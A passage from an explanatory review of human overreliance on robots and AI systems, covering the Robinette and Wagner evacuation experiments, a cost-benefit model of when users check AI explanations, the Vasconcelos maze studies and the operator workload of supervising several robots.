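The form of the decision may also matter. Someone choosing between two plans has a reason to compare them, while someone given a single suggestion can approve it without considering an alternative. Mercado's participants also saw all three displays and could learn from one what to look for in the next. No experiment has changed only one of these features, so the explanation remains tentative. Researchers could test it by repeating the convoy task with "1 hour" replaced by a clear statement such as "older than the commander's last report".

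### Following a robot that has already failed

People don't always become more careful after seeing a robot make mistakes. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) first had participants interact with a robot in an ordinary task to see how it behaved. The researchers then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and participants had to decide whether to follow the robot's directions. People followed it even after they had seen it fail.

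One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, said afterwards that a more important question might now be how to prevent people from trusting rescue robots too much (World Economic Forum, *Would you trust a robot to save your life?*, 2016). He later said more generally, in the summary of a talk, that people tend to rely on robots when they should not (Wagner, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, 2024).

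An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers seems to conflict with this result. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found that people lost significant trust in a guide robot after it failed once. Both results could hold if people trust the robot less but still follow it when an alarm sounds, because they have little time to look for another exit and the robot may seem to have been put there to guide them out. Participants in the later experiment may also have assumed that researchers would not lead them into real danger. If so, that experiment exaggerates how readily people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire.

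The robot did not explain its directions, so the experiment does not show what an explanation would have changed. A message such as "The main exit is blocked" might have made people follow the robot more readily, since they could not have checked the claim without walking towards the fire.

### The cost of checking

An explanation can reduce people's reliance on a machine by revealing that its recommendation is wrong, but only if they check the explanation. People who don't check may rely on the machine more, because they take the presence of any explanation as a sign of competence. In the experiment on deceptive reviews described earlier, highlighted words raised people's trust even when researchers had chosen the words at random.

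*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort and benefits of doing so against those of simply relying on the AI. Earlier research had found that adding explanations to an AI's answers did not reduce overreliance. The paper suggests this was because checking those explanations was often not worth the effort.

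A simple version of this idea is that a user checks a recommendation if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as the user sees it, d is the chance that a check would reveal it, L is the harm the error would do, and c is the effort of checking. In the following hypothetical example, L is 60, meaning that the user would spend up to 60 seconds of effort to avoid one error. The recommendations are wrong 10% of the time in every row, but the long explanation sounds so competent that the user puts the chance of an error at 4%.

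| | p | d | Benefit of checking (seconds) | Effort (seconds) | Does the user check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 10% | 50% | 3.0 | 4 | No |
| Short reason, easy to check | 10% | 90% | 5.4 | 2 | Yes |
| Long, technical reason | 4% | 90% | 2.2 | 6 | No |

Out of 100 recommendations, 10 are wrong. The user accepts all 10 when shown only the recommendation, only 1 when given a short explanation, and all 10 when given a long explanation, even though the long explanation contains enough information to catch 9 of them. If errors did twice as much harm, the user with no explanation would check, because the benefit of checking would rise to 6 seconds. The user with the long explanation still would not check, because the benefit would be only 4.3 seconds.

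Vasconcelos and colleagues found that costs and benefits of this kind affect what real users do, even though users don't calculate like this. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Overreliance on the AI was affected by the difficulty of the maze in the first study, the difficulty of the explanation in the second and third, and the amount of pay in the fourth. A person can find the way through a small maze without help, so an explanation saves little effort. In a large maze, checking a route the AI has drawn may be much quicker than searching for one.

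The fifth study put a value on different explanations by adapting cognitive effort discounting, a method from psychology in which people choose between a harder task for more money and an easier one for less. The money they give up to do the easier task shows how much they dislike the effort. Robot designers could use the same method to compare two explanations before building either into a product.

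This account fits Wright's results fairly well. Participants who saw only the suggested detour had to work out which danger on the map had prompted it, then remember whether the commander had mentioned that danger. With "Dense fog ahead", they could compare the two messages directly, which took less effort. The age of the information raised another question without answering it, and participants also reported more trust. However, Wright's team did not measure the effort of checking separately, and reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

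Lower effort does not help when the user has no way to check. Unlike a person checking whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, a remote operator cannot see whether there is fog two kilometres ahead of a convoy. If no other source reports on the fog, d is zero, and the robot's reason can only make its suggestion more persuasive. The robot would also have to supply evidence, such as the latest camera image of the road. Wright's participants could check RoboLeader only because they had the commander's messages.

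Supervising several robots makes the problem worse, since checking one robot's plan leaves less time for the others. Suppose each robot asks for approval of a plan every two minutes and a careful check takes 15 seconds. One robot then takes up an eighth of the operator's time, and eight robots take up all of it. With ten robots, 300 requests arrive in an hour, but the operator can check only 240. If 5% of plans are wrong, about three wrong plans an hour go unchecked, however conscientious the operator is. If explanations halved the time each check takes, the operator could check all 300 in under 38 minutes.
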